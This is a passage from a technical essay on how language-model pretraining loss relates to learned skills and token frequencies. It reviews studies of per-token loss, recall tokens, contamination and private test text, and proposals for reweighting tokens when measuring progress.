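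*Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed test so far. Wang and colleagues tracked the loss on individual tokens in more than 110 training runs, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. The loss on a typical token stayed high for some time, dropped fairly suddenly, and then levelled off. Many tokens dropped early and progressively fewer dropped later, with the timing approximately following a power law. When they gave every token's drop the same standard shape and kept only the measured times, they could still reproduce the rate at which the overall loss fell. They fitted a single drop to each token, so their method would miss the smaller steps that Michaud and colleagues saw.

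Loss tended to drop on frequent tokens before rare ones, as the theories predict. It dropped early on books, papers and general web text, later on mathematics and factual knowledge, and last on question answering, explicit reasoning and code. The drops were about the same size across kinds of text, with the median for each kind within 5 per cent of the overall median. This fits the assumption that each use of a skill reduces loss by about the same amount, whatever the skill is for.

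### Difficulty and distance

Factors other than frequency can also delay learning. Wang and colleagues also trained a model on arithmetic expressions of ten different lengths, with equal numbers of each. It still learned the short expressions first and the long ones last. The overall loss fell almost in a straight line, with no clear power law.

*Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) contrasts Hutter's model, in which a single feature determines the answer, with data built from layers of rules, much as sentences are made of phrases and phrases of words. A learner must infer the rules of each layer from patterns in the layer below, and the number of examples it needs grows exponentially with the number of layers. A model may therefore learn a skill late because the skill involves many layers, even if it is needed fairly often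 in text.

Other theories derive the scaling law without a list of skills. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) predict how fast the loss falls with more training data from two properties of a text: how quickly the statistical link between two tokens weakens with distance, and how much the uncertainty about the next token shrinks as the model sees more preceding text. Their predictions, made without fitting any parameters, closely matched the results for two types of model on simple children's stories and on Wikipedia text. Wang and colleagues' measurements are also consistent with this account, since the loss on tokens that depend on long stretches of context tended to drop late. *The semantic landscape paradigm for neural networks* (2023) describes training as a series of hops over barriers and obtains a power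 law from the spread of barrier heights, without a power law in the frequencies.

These accounts do not all conflict, because rare skills may also be the ones that have many parts or depend on distant clues. Wang and colleagues suggest that skills with many parts may be rare because simple patterns can combine in a rapidly growing number of ways, and each combination occurs less often than its parts.

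### What a small late fall in loss means

The table of skills can be read in two opposite ways. One is that the index barely reflects rare skills. Learning the first skill lowers the loss by 0.61 nats, while learning the 900 skills from the 101st to the 1,000th lowers it by 0.0054 nats in total, and the thousandth alone by 0.0000006. A researcher watching the loss would see no sign that the model had acquired the thousandth skill, however important it was.

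Once a model has learned the common skills, it can reduce the loss further only by learning rare ones. A fall of 0.0054 nats at that stage means 900 new skills, whereas at the start the same fall would be less than a hundredth of the reduction from learning the first skill. On this reading, even a tiny late improvement in loss indicates large gains in ability.

The writer Gwern Branwen argued for the second reading in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay about GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI announced in 2020. In the essay, a model that predicts text one character at a time needs 8 bits per character when it has learned nothing. Learning how common letters and spaces are brings this down to about 5, learning which words exist brings it to 3 or 4, and by about 2 bits its sentences begin to make sense. After that, each further gain is small and hard to achieve. For example, in "Janelle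 ate some ice cream, because she likes sweet things like ice cream", a model that doesn't connect names with pronouns has to guess between "he" and "she", which adds one bit to its loss. Spread over the sentence's 73 characters, that is only 0.014 bits per character, though any reader would notice the mistake. Contradictions across a longer passage, such as calling someone dead who was alive ten sentences earlier, add less than a ten-thousandth of a bit per character.

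Gwern puts human performance at about 0.7 bits per character and argues that a model falls short of that level because of everything it still fails to understand, including causality, logic and other people's intentions. Gwern writes that "the last bits are deepest" and compares them to decisions in a human life, where almost everyone handles almost every daily action equally well, but one bad choice among millions can put a person in prison. Elsewhere Gwern has described the smooth perplexity curve as the sum of hundreds or thousands of separate breakthroughs, and complained that it doesn't show which ability will come next. Interconnects' *How scaling changes model behavior* also suggests that small late changes in loss could be disproportionately valuable.

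*larger language models may disappoint you [or, an eternally unfinished draft]* objects that the abilities people care about might all depend on the last small reduction in loss, just above the floor. That reduction would still be valuable in principle, but reaching it might take an unattainable amount of compute, and it could be too small for any ordinary test set to distinguish from chance.

### Rare facts and rare reasoning

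The second reading also assumes that the late gains come from learning rare skills. They could instead come from learning names, obscure facts and the habits of particular authors, which are rare too. *The Scaling Hypothesis* raises this doubt when it describes a model that goes on "absorbing more and more literal data and facts" without learning to think. Gwern took GPT-3's ability to pick up new tasks from a few examples as an answer to it.

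The frequency theories give some reason to remain doubtful. A method of reasoning applies to many cases, whereas knowing a minor politician's birthplace helps only in texts about that politician. Suppose that one token in 100,000 requires a certain kind of inference, and that there are 10,000 obscure facts, each needed for one token in 100 million. If each saves 1 nat per use, learning the inference lowers the loss by 0.00001 nats and learning all the facts lowers it by 0.0001. The model should also learn the inference first, because it is a thousand times as common as any one fact, so the last reductions in loss would come mostly from trivia. But if the inference is hard to learn, it could come after the facts, just as long expressions came last in Wang and colleagues' arithmetic experiment.

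Their measurements on real text partly support Gwern, since models learned reasoning and code later on average than factual knowledge. But these averages cover whole kinds of text, not just the reasoning steps. Models also learned rare tokens late, as one would expect if names and facts made up much of the tail. And when a model learns a token does not show how much loss remains at the end of training. To find out whether the remaining loss lies in reasoning, researchers have to sort the tokens that models still predict badly.

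A comparison with human readers counts against the strongest form of Gwern's argument. According to the essay, a model with a loss below 0.7 bits per character could replace people in any kind of writing job. Greene's model with 14 billion parameters reached 0.60 bits per byte, or roughly per character, on English news, yet a model of that size is far from able to do every writing job. The comparison is imprecise because the texts differ and estimates of human performance are rough. Such a model can make up for weaker reasoning by knowing far more names, facts and stock phrases than any one reader does, because the loss adds together the effects of knowledge and reasoning.

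### Frequency and value

None of these theories considers how valuable a skill is to people. When Michaud and colleagues call one skill more useful than another, they mean that it lowers the loss more. A model would learn a step in a medical diagnosis and the nickname of a football club at the same point if both were needed equally often and lowered the loss by the same amount each time.

The same loss curve can imply different amounts of value, depending on what each skill is assumed to be worth. If every skill is worth the same, total value is proportional to the number of skills learned, n. Since the reducible loss R is proportional to n^(−α), value is then proportional to R^(−1/α). Halving the reducible loss would double the value if α is 1, multiply it by about 7 if α is 0.348, and multiply it by about 4,200 if α is 0.083. If a skill's worth is instead proportional to how often texts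 require it, value rises in proportion to the fall in loss. In the example with α at 1, the first skill is then worth more than all the others combined.

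## Which tokens account for the loss in real text

Researchers study what the loss measures by recording it on every token of a real text and sorting the tokens into groups. The studies from 2022 to 2024 used models that are weak by current standards, so their exact figures are mainly of historical interest, but later studies have looked at newer models. Outsiders can't break down the OpenAI loss curve that Cotra and Denain analysed this way, because it gives only one average for each model.

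### A few thousand frequent types

*A Benchmark for Evaluating Language Model Fit* (Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) introduced Paloma, a collection of test texts in English and code. It has about 124 million tokens from 16 sources, divided into 546 domains such as individual Reddit forums, programming languages and academic fields. Most domains contribute about the same number of tokens, so a small academic field has roughly as much weight in the average loss as a large website.

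The team also trained six 1-billion-parameter models, each on a different collection of text. All six used the same tokenizer and about 150 billion training tokens, and the team removed training documents that overlapped with the test texts. Any difference in loss should therefore come from the choice of training text.

One of these models, trained only on filtered web pages, had a perplexity of 14 on one set of academic papers and 391,171 on another. The second figure is worse than guessing uniformly, which would give a perplexity of about 50,000, the size of the model's vocabulary. The second set of papers included their typesetting code, and the filters had probably removed almost all such code from the training text. The model's high loss on these papers was therefore mostly due to formatting, which makes it a poor measure of scientific knowledge.

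Magnusson and colleagues used a Pythia model with 7 billion parameters to find out which types account for the loss. The model predicted frequent types better than rare ones on average, but the frequent types occurred so often that they still made up much of the total loss. About half of the loss came from 5 per cent of the types, or roughly 2,500 vocabulary entries. The ranking behind this figure is approximate because it orders types by their identification numbers, which a tokenizer assigns roughly from most to least frequent. Magnusson and colleagues found similar results for other models and sources.

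Kim found an even higher concentration by counting whole words. In Kim's small models, the 2,500 most frequent words accounted for nearly three quarters of the loss, about the same as those words' share of the text. A group's share of the loss depends on the model as well as the text. In Pythia models tested on Paloma, the top 2,500 words accounted for about 48 per cent of the loss with 160 million parameters and almost 70 per cent with 1 billion or more.

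### Frequency and difficulty in computer code

In *Perplexed*, Cooper and Scholak (2024) examined the loss of SantaCoder, a 1.1-billion-parameter code model, on 49,325 Python files. Types that occurred more often in the files tended to have a lower average loss. The rank correlation was −0.319, where −1 would mean that a more frequent type always had a lower loss. Cooper and Scholak warn that this doesn't establish a causal link.

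Nine of the ten token types with the highest loss occurred only once, but so did the type with the lowest loss, "usiness", which was presumably easy to predict because the preceding token was "B". When Cooper and Scholak grouped tokens by their role in the program, such as number, operator or function name, the correlation between frequency and loss almost disappeared (−0.034).

Cooper and Scholak also compared two kinds of function call. An internal call uses a function defined elsewhere in the same project, while an external call uses one from outside it, often from a popular library. Internal calls should be harder to predict, because the model is less likely to have seen the function in training. Cooper and Scholak sorted the tokens in these calls into twelve groups by role, and internal calls had the higher loss in ten of them. Averaged over the twelve groups, the loss was 0.78 nats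 for internal calls and 0.64 for external ones.

That average gives every group the same weight. Weighting each group by how often it occurs, as pretraining loss does, reverses the order. Cooper and Scholak's counts then give an average of 0.72 nats for internal calls and 0.77 for external ones. Names, which the model predicted well, made up about half of the tokens in internal calls and a quarter in external calls. External calls contained more quoted text and opening brackets, which were harder to predict. The average loss alone would therefore suggest that SantaCoder was better at internal calls, although it was worse at them in most respects. Internal calls also made up only 0.7 per cent of the tokens in the comparison, so even a large improvement on them would hardly affect the overall loss.

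### Gains at the expense of rare words

In *Better Language Model with Hypernym Class Prediction*, Bai, Sordoni and colleagues (2022) found signs that a model can improve on average while getting worse at rare words. They trained small models on WikiText-103, about 103 million words from Wikipedia, and tracked the loss on nouns of different frequencies. With more training, an ordinary model got worse at predicting rare nouns.

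Bai and colleagues then compared two versions of a model that differed only in their training settings. The better-tuned version had 0.9 lower perplexity. Each time a noun occurred in the test text, they recorded which version gave the correct word a higher probability. The better-tuned version did so more often in every frequency group except the rarest. They suggest that tuning may have improved the prediction of frequent words at the expense of rare ones.

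This trade-off is avoidable. Bai and colleagues' method replaces some nouns with a broader category early in training, so that "iron" and "magnesium" both become "metallic element", and later switches back to the exact words. It lowered the test perplexity of their smallest model from 36.5 to 35.9 and improved the prediction of nouns in every frequency group, most of all the rare ones. Better tuning also lowered perplexity by less than one point, but it worsened the prediction of the rarest nouns.

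Larger models seem to improve mainly on frequent words, without getting worse on rare ones. Kim compared models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters from two families, Pythia and the newer OLMo-2. The frequent words were the top 2,500 on a list of 333,333 words from the web, and the rare words were the bottom 10,000.

| Model family | Loss on frequent words, 1B to 7B | Loss on rare words, 1B to 7B |
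|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 3.01 to 2.55 | 4.99 to 4.93 |
| OLMo-2 | 2.60 to 2.20 | 4.27 to 4.19 |

In both families, the loss fell by about 15 per cent on frequent words and by 2 per cent or less on rare ones. The weights would still make no difference if the reducible loss had fallen by the same proportion in both groups. For OLMo-2, the loss fell by 0.40 nats on frequent words and 0.08 on rare ones, so the reducible loss on rare words would have to be a fifth of that on frequent words. That would be at most 0.52 nats, leaving at least 3.75 of the 4.27 nats on rare words unavoidable. This is possible, because a text may contain few hints that an obscure word is about to appear. If the proportions differ, the improvement from larger models depends on the weight given to rare words. Rare words may also need even more training or larger models, given the order of learning that Wang and colleagues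 measured.

Larger models improve so little on rare words on average that they sometimes predict them worse than smaller models do. Magnusson and colleagues found that the Pythia model with 7 billion parameters had a lower perplexity than the one with 1 billion in every domain, yet the smaller model had the lower average loss on between 8.5 and 32.1 per cent of types, depending on the source. Most of these types were rare, and an average over a few occurrences is noisy, so chance may explain many of these cases. It can't easily explain all of them, because in one source the smaller model was better at predicting "I", which occurred 14,703 times.

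### Recall tokens

A small group of tokens can nevertheless account for most of the difference between two models. Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023) found such a group in *Zoology*, which compares designs for language models. Transformers use attention, which compares each token with all the earlier ones and can pick out whichever are relevant. Attention takes a lot of computation on long texts, so researchers have developed gated convolutions, which need less because they combine earlier tokens using filters that stay the same whatever the text. Arora and colleagues trained 17 models of both kinds on the same data. The best gated convolutions came close to attention, with perplexity 0.35 to 2.14 points higher, depending on model size.

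Arora and colleagues noticed that the gated convolutions had trouble recalling pairs of words from earlier in the text. If an article mentions Tim Rice and later says "Tim" again, a reader can guess that "Rice" comes next. To find such cases automatically, they looked for pairs of consecutive tokens that had already occurred in the same passage. They left out pairs that occurred more than 1,250 times in the training data, such as "of the", because a model can memorise those. The second token in each remaining pair counted as a recall token. This rule is only a rough guide to where recall is needed, since it misses text that refers back to something in different words.

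Recall tokens made up 6.4 per cent of the test text. The following losses are for an attention model with 125 million parameters and H3, a gated convolution model with 168 million.

| Tokens | Occurrence share | Loss with attention | Loss with H3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall tokens | 6.4% | 0.77 | 1.91 |
| Other tokens | 93.6% | 2.52 | 2.53 |
| All tokens | 100% | 2.40 | 2.49 |

H3 was almost as good as attention on ordinary tokens but far worse at recall. Its loss on recall tokens was 1.14 nats higher. Weighted by the share of all tokens that are recall tokens, that difference accounts for about 0.07 nats of the overall gap of 0.09. Arora and colleagues attribute an average of 82 per cent of the gap to recall tokens across their comparisons of gated convolutions with attention. Even a gated convolution model with 1.4 billion parameters was worse at recall than an attention model with 70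 million.

To test whether a lack of attention was to blame for the gap in loss, researchers added a limited form of it to a convolutional model. The best of these hybrids closed 97.4 per cent of the gap. Recall is therefore one of the clearest cases in which researchers have traced a difference in loss to a particular ability.

The weakness appeared in the index, but only as a gap of 0.09 nats. Researchers had also overlooked the problem because gated convolutions did well on artificial recall tests, which required only one recall per text and used a small vocabulary.

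*Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar concentration of gains. It compares models that start training with the usual random parameter values to models that start with smaller ones. The smaller values lowered the average loss on a test text of 4 billion tokens, but most tokens changed little or got slightly worse. The improvement came from large gains on a minority of tokens, which the paper describes as difficult but learnable. It attributes these gains to better use of nearby context and better reasoning. Because the loss is a mean, large gains on a few tokens can outweigh slightly worse predictions on many, whereas a median would not have shown the improvement.

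### One arithmetic question, word by word

Text about mathematics also contains many tokens that have nothing to do with mathematical ability. Herel and Mikolov (2024), in *Thinking Tokens for Language Modeling*, published the probability that a small model gave to each word in "What is the remainder when 8922293 is divided by 263? 18". They tested the model with and without an extra blank token after every word, which was intended to give it more time to compute. The losses below are those probabilities converted to nats.

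| Token | Original model | With blank tokens |
|---|---|---|
| remainder | 2.83 | 0.94 |
| 8922293 | 11.64 | 10.45 |
| 263 | 10.28 | 10.05 |
| 18 | 3.90 | 3.95 |
| The eight other tokens | 1.54 | 1.58 |
| Total | 30.19 | 26.97 |

Only the "18" requires calculation, and it accounts for 13 per cent of the original model's loss, so perfect arithmetic could remove at most 3.90 of the 30.19 nats. The two numbers in the question account for another 73 per cent, but mathematical skill doesn't help predict which numbers a question will use.

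Herel and Mikolov give this sentence as an example that benefits from the blank tokens. The total loss fell by 3.2 nats, but the model became slightly worse at predicting the answer. Most of the improvement came from "remainder", which shows only that the model got better at predicting what the question would be about. In a text with more than one kind of question, this gain would look like progress in mathematics even if the model never learned to divide.

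This example uses a single sentence and a very small model, and current models can do the division easily. But they can't predict the numbers in the question any better than other models can. Herel and Mikolov remark that mistakes in reasoning about numbers affect the average loss far less than getting the frequencies of the most common words right.

### Points where the reasoning branches

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, studied reasoning in text that a model writes itself. They had Qwen3-8B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, work through problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. At each of more than a million positions, they measured how uncertain the model was about its next token. Their measure is the entropy of the model's probabilities,

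H = −Σ p(v) · ln p(v)

where p(v) is the probability of token v and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The entropy is zero when the model is certain. If the model picks its next token at random according to these probabilities, H is also its expected loss on that token.

At about half of the positions the entropy was below 0.01, so the model gave nearly all the probability to one token. At the most uncertain fifth it was above 0.672, close to the entropy of a fair coin toss. Based on these figures, the more certain half of the tokens would contribute less than 4 per cent of the model's expected loss on its own writing.

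The tokens with the highest average entropy included "however", "since", "thus", "suppose" and "assume", which often begin a new step or change the direction of an argument. Those with the lowest average entropy included word endings and parts of formulas, where the model was completing something it had already begun. Wang, Yu and colleagues call the uncertain positions forks, because the reasoning could continue in several ways.

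They tested how much the forks matter by training models with reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. One version updated the model's parameters using all the tokens in its answers, while another used only the 20 per cent about which the model was most uncertain.

| Base model | Average score, all tokens | Average score, most uncertain 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 53.7 | 54.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 61.4 | 64.4 |
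| Qwen3-32B | 66.6 | 70.7 |

The scores are averages over six mathematics benchmarks. Leaving out 80 per cent of the tokens did not lower the smallest model's score and raised the scores of the larger ones. Training only on the omitted tokens gave much worse results. The remaining fifth thus provided nearly all the useful training signal, and many of its tokens were everyday words that would be among the frequent types in a count like Paloma's.

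As the models became better at reasoning, the forks that were most uncertain before training tended to become even more uncertain. This makes sense if a problem has several good solutions, because a model that knows more of them has more ways to continue. A human-written text contains only one continuation, so a model that spreads its probability over several good ones will have a higher loss on it than a model that happens to favour the one the writer chose. Loss on human text could therefore stay the same, or even rise, at the points where a model has become a better reasoner. Wang, Yu and colleagues did not measure this, since they examined text the models generated.

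### Rare tokens and valuable tokens

Rarity is a poor guide to which tokens matter. "Not" is one of the most common words in English, and leaving it out of a theorem reverses the claim. Digits are also common, and one wrong digit can ruin a calculation. The surname of a passer-by quoted in a news story may be extremely rare, but the story would hardly change with a different name. Other rare tokens matter a great deal, such as the name of a drug in a prescription. Giving rare types more weight would make the drug name count more, but it would also make surnames and spelling mistakes count more and "not" count less.

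The value of a token can also differ from the value of the ability needed to predict it. It rarely matters whether a model can supply "Rice" after "Tim". But a programmer wants a model to recall a variable's name from earlier in the file, and a mathematician wants it to recall what a symbol stands for. A model may use the same ability in all of these cases, and the recall tokens in Arora and colleagues' test include both trivial and important uses.

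A token also affects the text that follows it. *Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining* (2026) questions the common assumption that a token's contribution to training is the same as the loss on that token. The same doubt applies when researchers use loss to judge a finished model. The test always supplies the correct preceding words, so failing to predict "not" does not affect later predictions. When a model writes its own proof, it continues from its own words, and everything after a missing "not" may be wrong.

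Suppose a model gives the right token a probability of 0.5 at two places in a proof. At the first, the alternative is a synonym, such as "because" for "since". At the second, the alternative is a minus sign where the proof needs a plus. The loss is 0.69 nats in both places, but only the wrong sign would make the proof invalid.

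## What happens when the test text or the weights are changed

Pretraining loss depends on both the model and the test text. Researchers can change the index by testing the same models on a different text, which changes how much each domain counts, or by keeping the text and reweighting its tokens. If neither change affected the ranking of models or the measured pace of progress, token frequencies would matter little in practice.

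### Why laboratories test on private code

A test text has to be new to the model. Training collections include so much of the public web that they often contain test material by accident, which researchers call contamination. Contamination affects benchmarks too. In August 2024, OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks that became a standard measure of coding ability. In *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026), the company said it had dropped the benchmark because material from it had leaked into training data and some of its tests were faulty.

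Even a little contamination can distort the loss, because a model predicts a memorised passage almost perfectly. Suppose a model has a loss of 0.90 nats on a test text, and a newer model that is no better has memorised 1 per cent of that text. The newer model's loss will be about 0.891. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham estimate that the loss of OpenAI's models on its code fell by 0.022 a year until early 2026. At that rate, the memorised passages would look like five months of progress.

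A company's own code is convenient test text because it has never been on the public web. According to Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5*, OpenAI deliberately kept its monorepo, the single repository that holds the company's code, out of the training data for GPT-4.5. It then used loss on such private text as the main measure of the model's quality.

The drawback is that outsiders can't see the text, so they can't count how often each kind of token occurs in it. They also can't compare companies directly. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report on Kaplan's reply to OpenAI, explains that each company measures loss on its own code, so only the slopes of the curves are comparable. Even the slopes are only roughly comparable. If the reducible loss is 0.30 nats on one company's code and 0.60 on another's, cutting the reducible loss by 10 per cent lowers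 the first company's loss by 0.03 nats and the second's by 0.06, so the second would seem to be progressing twice as fast.

Pachocki wants to use loss to compare developers, which would work better if they were all tested on the same text. But if every developer has the text, any of them could train on it. An outside body could keep the text and run the tests itself, or researchers could collect newly written text for each round and retest the older models on it.

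Keeping the test text private doesn't prevent every distortion. oaoage reports that Anthropic is concerned, among other things, that a developer can shift the loss by changing how it trains the model or formats the test text. Results on the academic papers in Paloma showed how much unfamiliar formatting can raise the loss. Magnusson and colleagues built this collection because loss on one kind of text may not carry over to others.

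### The objection that newer models train on more code

The philosopher Toby Ord raised a different objection to OpenAI's curve. As Ivanov summarises it, developers have emphasised code more when training recent models, so a falling loss on code may partly reflect that shift, in which case the curve would exaggerate the models' general improvement. Raschka takes the curve as evidence that pretraining is still improving, and also says developers can make further gains by adjusting the share of code in the training data.

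The scaling law of Besiroglu and colleagues gives an idea of how large the effect could be. In that law, the part of the reducible loss due to limited training data is B/D^0.366, where D is the number of training tokens. Suppose, as an extreme case, that only code helps a model predict code and only prose helps it predict prose. Two models have the same size and total number of training tokens, but code makes up 10 per cent of one model's tokens and 40 per cent of the other's.

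| Part of the loss due to limited data | Model trained on 10% code | Model trained on 40% code |
|---|---|---|
| On code | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| On prose | 1.00 | 1.16 |

The figures are relative to the model with less code. The other model has four times as much code, which cuts this part of its loss on code by 40 per cent. It also has a third less prose, so its loss on prose rises. A test on code and a test on prose would therefore rank the two models differently, although neither used more compute or a better method. The real effect is probably smaller, because code and prose have much in common.

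For a company that mainly wants its models to write software, the lower loss on code is real progress. Ord's objection applies when people read the curve as a measure of intelligence in general. It explains the long decline better than the sudden acceleration in early 2026, since the emphasis on code would have had to increase much faster at about that time. OpenAI doesn't publish the make-up of its training data, so outsiders can't check whether it did.

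Ord has also suggested that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. Don't Worry About the Vase doubts this but considers it possible, and notes that OpenAI acknowledges having only a small amount of held-out data. Chance alone is unlikely to be the problem. If the difference between two models' errors has a standard deviation of 0.5 nats across tokens, a sample of 100,000 independent tokens would measure the average difference to within about 0.0016 nats, far less than the 0.022 nats by which the loss fell each year. Tokens in the same file are not independent, so the true uncertainty would be larger. A small sample could also contain an unusual mixture of programs, and adding more tokens from the same files would not correct that.

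### The same models on three mixtures of text

Measuring the same models on text other than code tests Ord's objection directly. Ivanov did this in November 2026 with 19 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The models have between 8 billion and 1 trillion parameters and were released between January 2025 and July 2026. The study includes every open-weight reasoning model with an available base model and a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, except DeepSeek V4 Pro, which was too large for the machine.

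Ivanov measured the loss of each base model on three mixtures of text: web text, code and miscellaneous material of the kind used in pretraining. Each mixture combined three datasets, and all the text was newer than the training data of every model, which rules out contamination. Ivanov also adjusted the losses so that they did not depend on the tokenizer, and then fitted the equation

ECI = b₀ + b₁ · L + b₂ · t

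Here ECI is the score of the finished reasoning model, L is the loss of its base model, t is the finished model's release date in years, and the three b's are constants. The equation accounts for 90 per cent of the variance in the scores. The estimate of b₂ is 6.9 points a year, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 4.8 to 9.0. So if two reasoning models were released a year apart and their base models had the same loss, the later one would score about 6.9 points higher on average.

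For comparison, Ivanov applied Epoch AI's method to the best open-weight reasoning models available at each date. Their scores rose by 13.3 points a year (90 per cent interval: 11.6 to 14.9). Scores at a fixed loss therefore rose 52 per cent as fast as the best open-weight scores (95 per cent interval: 35 to 75 per cent).

The result was much the same whichever of the three mixtures Ivanov used. If Ord's objection applied strongly to these models, the mixtures should have disagreed. Suppose that a model's score depends on its loss on text in general, G, and that extra training on code lowers its loss on code by a further s nats each year:

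L_code = G − s · t

Replacing L with G in Ivanov's equation, and then writing G as L_code + s · t, gives

ECI = b₀ + b₁ · L_code + (b₂ + b₁ · s) · t

A higher loss goes with a lower score, so b₁ is negative. The estimated yearly rise at fixed loss would therefore be smaller on code than on web text. Ivanov found no large difference and concluded that the objection does not matter much.

This is good evidence against a large distortion in open-weight models, but weaker evidence about OpenAI's models, whose training data could have changed more. Ivanov is likewise unsure whether the 52 per cent carries over to closed models. With only 19 models, some estimates are also fragile. Simple changes of method had little effect, but drastic ones, such as using only one company's models, could move the figure more. Even then, 52 per cent stayed within the margin of error.

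The models' losses on the three mixtures correlated strongly, so the models ranked in a similar order overall on each mixture. Some of this agreement must come from the wide range of sizes, because a model with a trillion parameters will usually predict both prose and code better than one with 8 billion. Two models of similar ability could still rank in a different order on different mixtures. When Ivanov compared individual datasets, the losses still correlated, but not always as strongly.

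Even if the mixtures agreed perfectly, loss might still obscure gains in reasoning. Changing the text changes the weights of domains, but within each text, tokens are still weighted by how often they occur. Of the two invented methods described earlier, one halves the loss on reasoning steps and the other cuts the loss on common text by 3 per cent. Suppose names and facts make up 9 per cent of each mixture, but the share of reasoning steps differs.

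| Mixture | Reasoning steps | Fall in loss from the reasoning method | Fall in loss from the common-text method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web text | 0.5% | 0.005 | 0.041 |
| Code | 2% | 0.020 | 0.040 |
| Miscellaneous | 1% | 0.010 | 0.041 |

The common-text method ranks first on all three mixtures, but a text with 10 per cent reasoning steps would reverse the order, so the agreement between the mixtures does not show that the choice of text is unimportant. Ivanov's mixtures can reveal a bias towards code, but to find a bias shared by code, web text and nearly everything else people write, researchers have to change the token weights.

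### Predicting loss on one text from loss on another

Ivanov compared finished models from many companies, which differ in several ways at once. Controlled experiments give a clearer picture of how losses on different texts are related. Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, trained models on six collections of text, some made up entirely of code and others with none, and also measured their losses on 11 benchmark tasks. They found that a simple curve connects the loss L₀ on one text to the loss L₁ on another:

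L₁ − E₁ ≈ K · (L₀ − E₀)^κ

E₀ and E₁ are the fitted floors of the two losses, and K and κ are also fitted constants. The same form of curve relates one model's loss on its training text to its loss on a different text, and relates the losses of two models trained on different texts with the same amount of compute. The predictions were still good at 20 times the largest amount of compute used to fit the curves.

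The exponent κ determines whether the reducible losses on the two texts fall by the same percentage. If κ is 1, a 10 per cent fall on the first text corresponds to a 10 per cent fall on the second. If κ is 1.2, the loss on the second text falls by about 12 per cent, because 0.9^1.2 is about 0.88. The measured pace of progress can therefore depend on the text, whether expressed as a percentage or in nats, even when the two losses are closely linked.

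Measuring progress in compute can remove this difference. Suppose that the reducible loss on the first text is A · C^(−a), where C is training compute. According to the curve, the reducible loss on the second text is then

K · (A · C^(−a))^κ = K · A^κ · C^(−aκ)

Suppose a new training method lowers the loss on the first text as much as doubling the compute would, and its models stay on the same curve. With a = 0.15 and κ = 1.2, the reducible loss falls by 9.9 per cent on the first text and 11.7 per cent on the second. Doubling the compute without the new method would lower the two losses by the same amounts, so the compute-equivalent gain is 2 on both texts and on any mixture of them.

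A method that moves models off the curve can produce different gains on different texts. In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan and colleagues studied which changes do this by comparing models that differed in size, training settings, design and training data. The data largely determined the curve, and the other differences had little effect. Even Llama models, which are Transformers, and Mamba models, which process text in a very different way, fell close to the same curve when trained on the same data.

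The choice of test text therefore matters most when progress comes from better data, which may account for most recent progress. Patel and Han combined training methods and public text collections from different years between 2019 and 2025, using training runs of 10^19 operations, which is small by current standards. In these runs, they found that improvements in data had a compute-equivalent gain of 12.0 on benchmark scores, compared with 3.7 for improvements in the models.

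A change in architecture can also move a model off the curve, even if its average loss over a whole text barely changes. In Arora and colleagues' comparison, the model without attention did worse almost only on recall tokens, which made up 6.4 per cent of the text, so the overall gap in loss was only 0.09 nats. If recall tokens made up 20 per cent of the text and the loss on each type of token stayed the same, the gap would be about 0.24 nats.

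### Counting each word type once

All the losses so far give every token occurrence in a text the same weight. Researchers who want to change this can give the token at position t a weight uₜ of their own choosing:

L_u = Σ uₜ · (−ln p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁)) / Σ uₜ

Both sums run over all positions in the text. Setting every uₜ to 1 gives the ordinary loss. The proposals below differ mainly in who chooses the weights and how.

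Dudy and Bedrick argue in *Are Some Words Worth More than Others?* (2020) that ordinary measures mostly test a model on common words, because these words make up most of any text, as Zipf's law describes. A model can score well on these measures while handling rare words badly, and may then produce dull and repetitive writing. They propose two new measures for a simple word-prediction task. When they tested several widely used English models with the new measures, they found differences in behaviour that the usual measures did not show.

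A loss can follow the same idea by counting each type once. If type v occurs n_v times, each occurrence gets a weight of 1/n_v. The loss becomes

L_type = (1/V) · Σ L_v

where V is the number of types in the text, L_v is the mean loss on type v, and the sum runs over all the types.

Changing the weights can reverse a ranking. Kim's model with the largest vocabulary had a lower ordinary loss than the one with the smallest. Its loss was about 0.1 nats lower on the 2,500 most frequent words and 2.2 nats higher on the 20,000 rarest. If each of these 22,500 words counts once, its average loss is just over 1.9 nats higher than that of the model with the smallest vocabulary.

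This ranking is probably not the better one. A reader of the models' output would see the 2,500 frequent words constantly and most of the others hardly ever. Equal weights also make the measure noisy, because a type that occurs once counts as much as "the". Whoever compiles the list of types also largely determines the weights. If the list has separate entries for "run", "runs" and "running", the verb gets three times the weight it would have as a single entry.

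### Weighting tokens that need distant context

In *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?*, Fang, Wang and colleagues (2024) chose weights to measure how well a model uses long contexts. They argue that a model can have low perplexity on long documents and still be bad at using them, because most tokens depend only on the few sentences before them. The average is therefore a poor measure of whether the model can use information from much earlier.

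Their measure, LongPPL, keeps only the tokens for which the distant text matters. A separate model, the evaluator, predicts each token twice, once with the long preceding text and once with only the most recent part of it. Writing p₀ for the evaluator's probabilities, the weight uₜ is 1 if both

ln p₀(xₜ | long context) − ln p₀(xₜ | short context) > α

ln p₀(xₜ | long context) > β

and 0 otherwise. The researchers choose the thresholds α and β. They then compute the perplexity of the model under test on the remaining tokens alone.

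Suppose α is 2, β is −2, and a contract names the buyer on page 1 and again on page 40. The evaluator gives the name on page 40 a probability of 0.60 if it has the whole contract and 0.02 if it has only the last few paragraphs. The difference in logarithms is 3.4, which is above α, and ln 0.60 is −0.5, which is above β, so the name counts. A nearby "the", with probabilities of 0.90 and 0.88, does not count because the difference in logarithms is only about 0.02.

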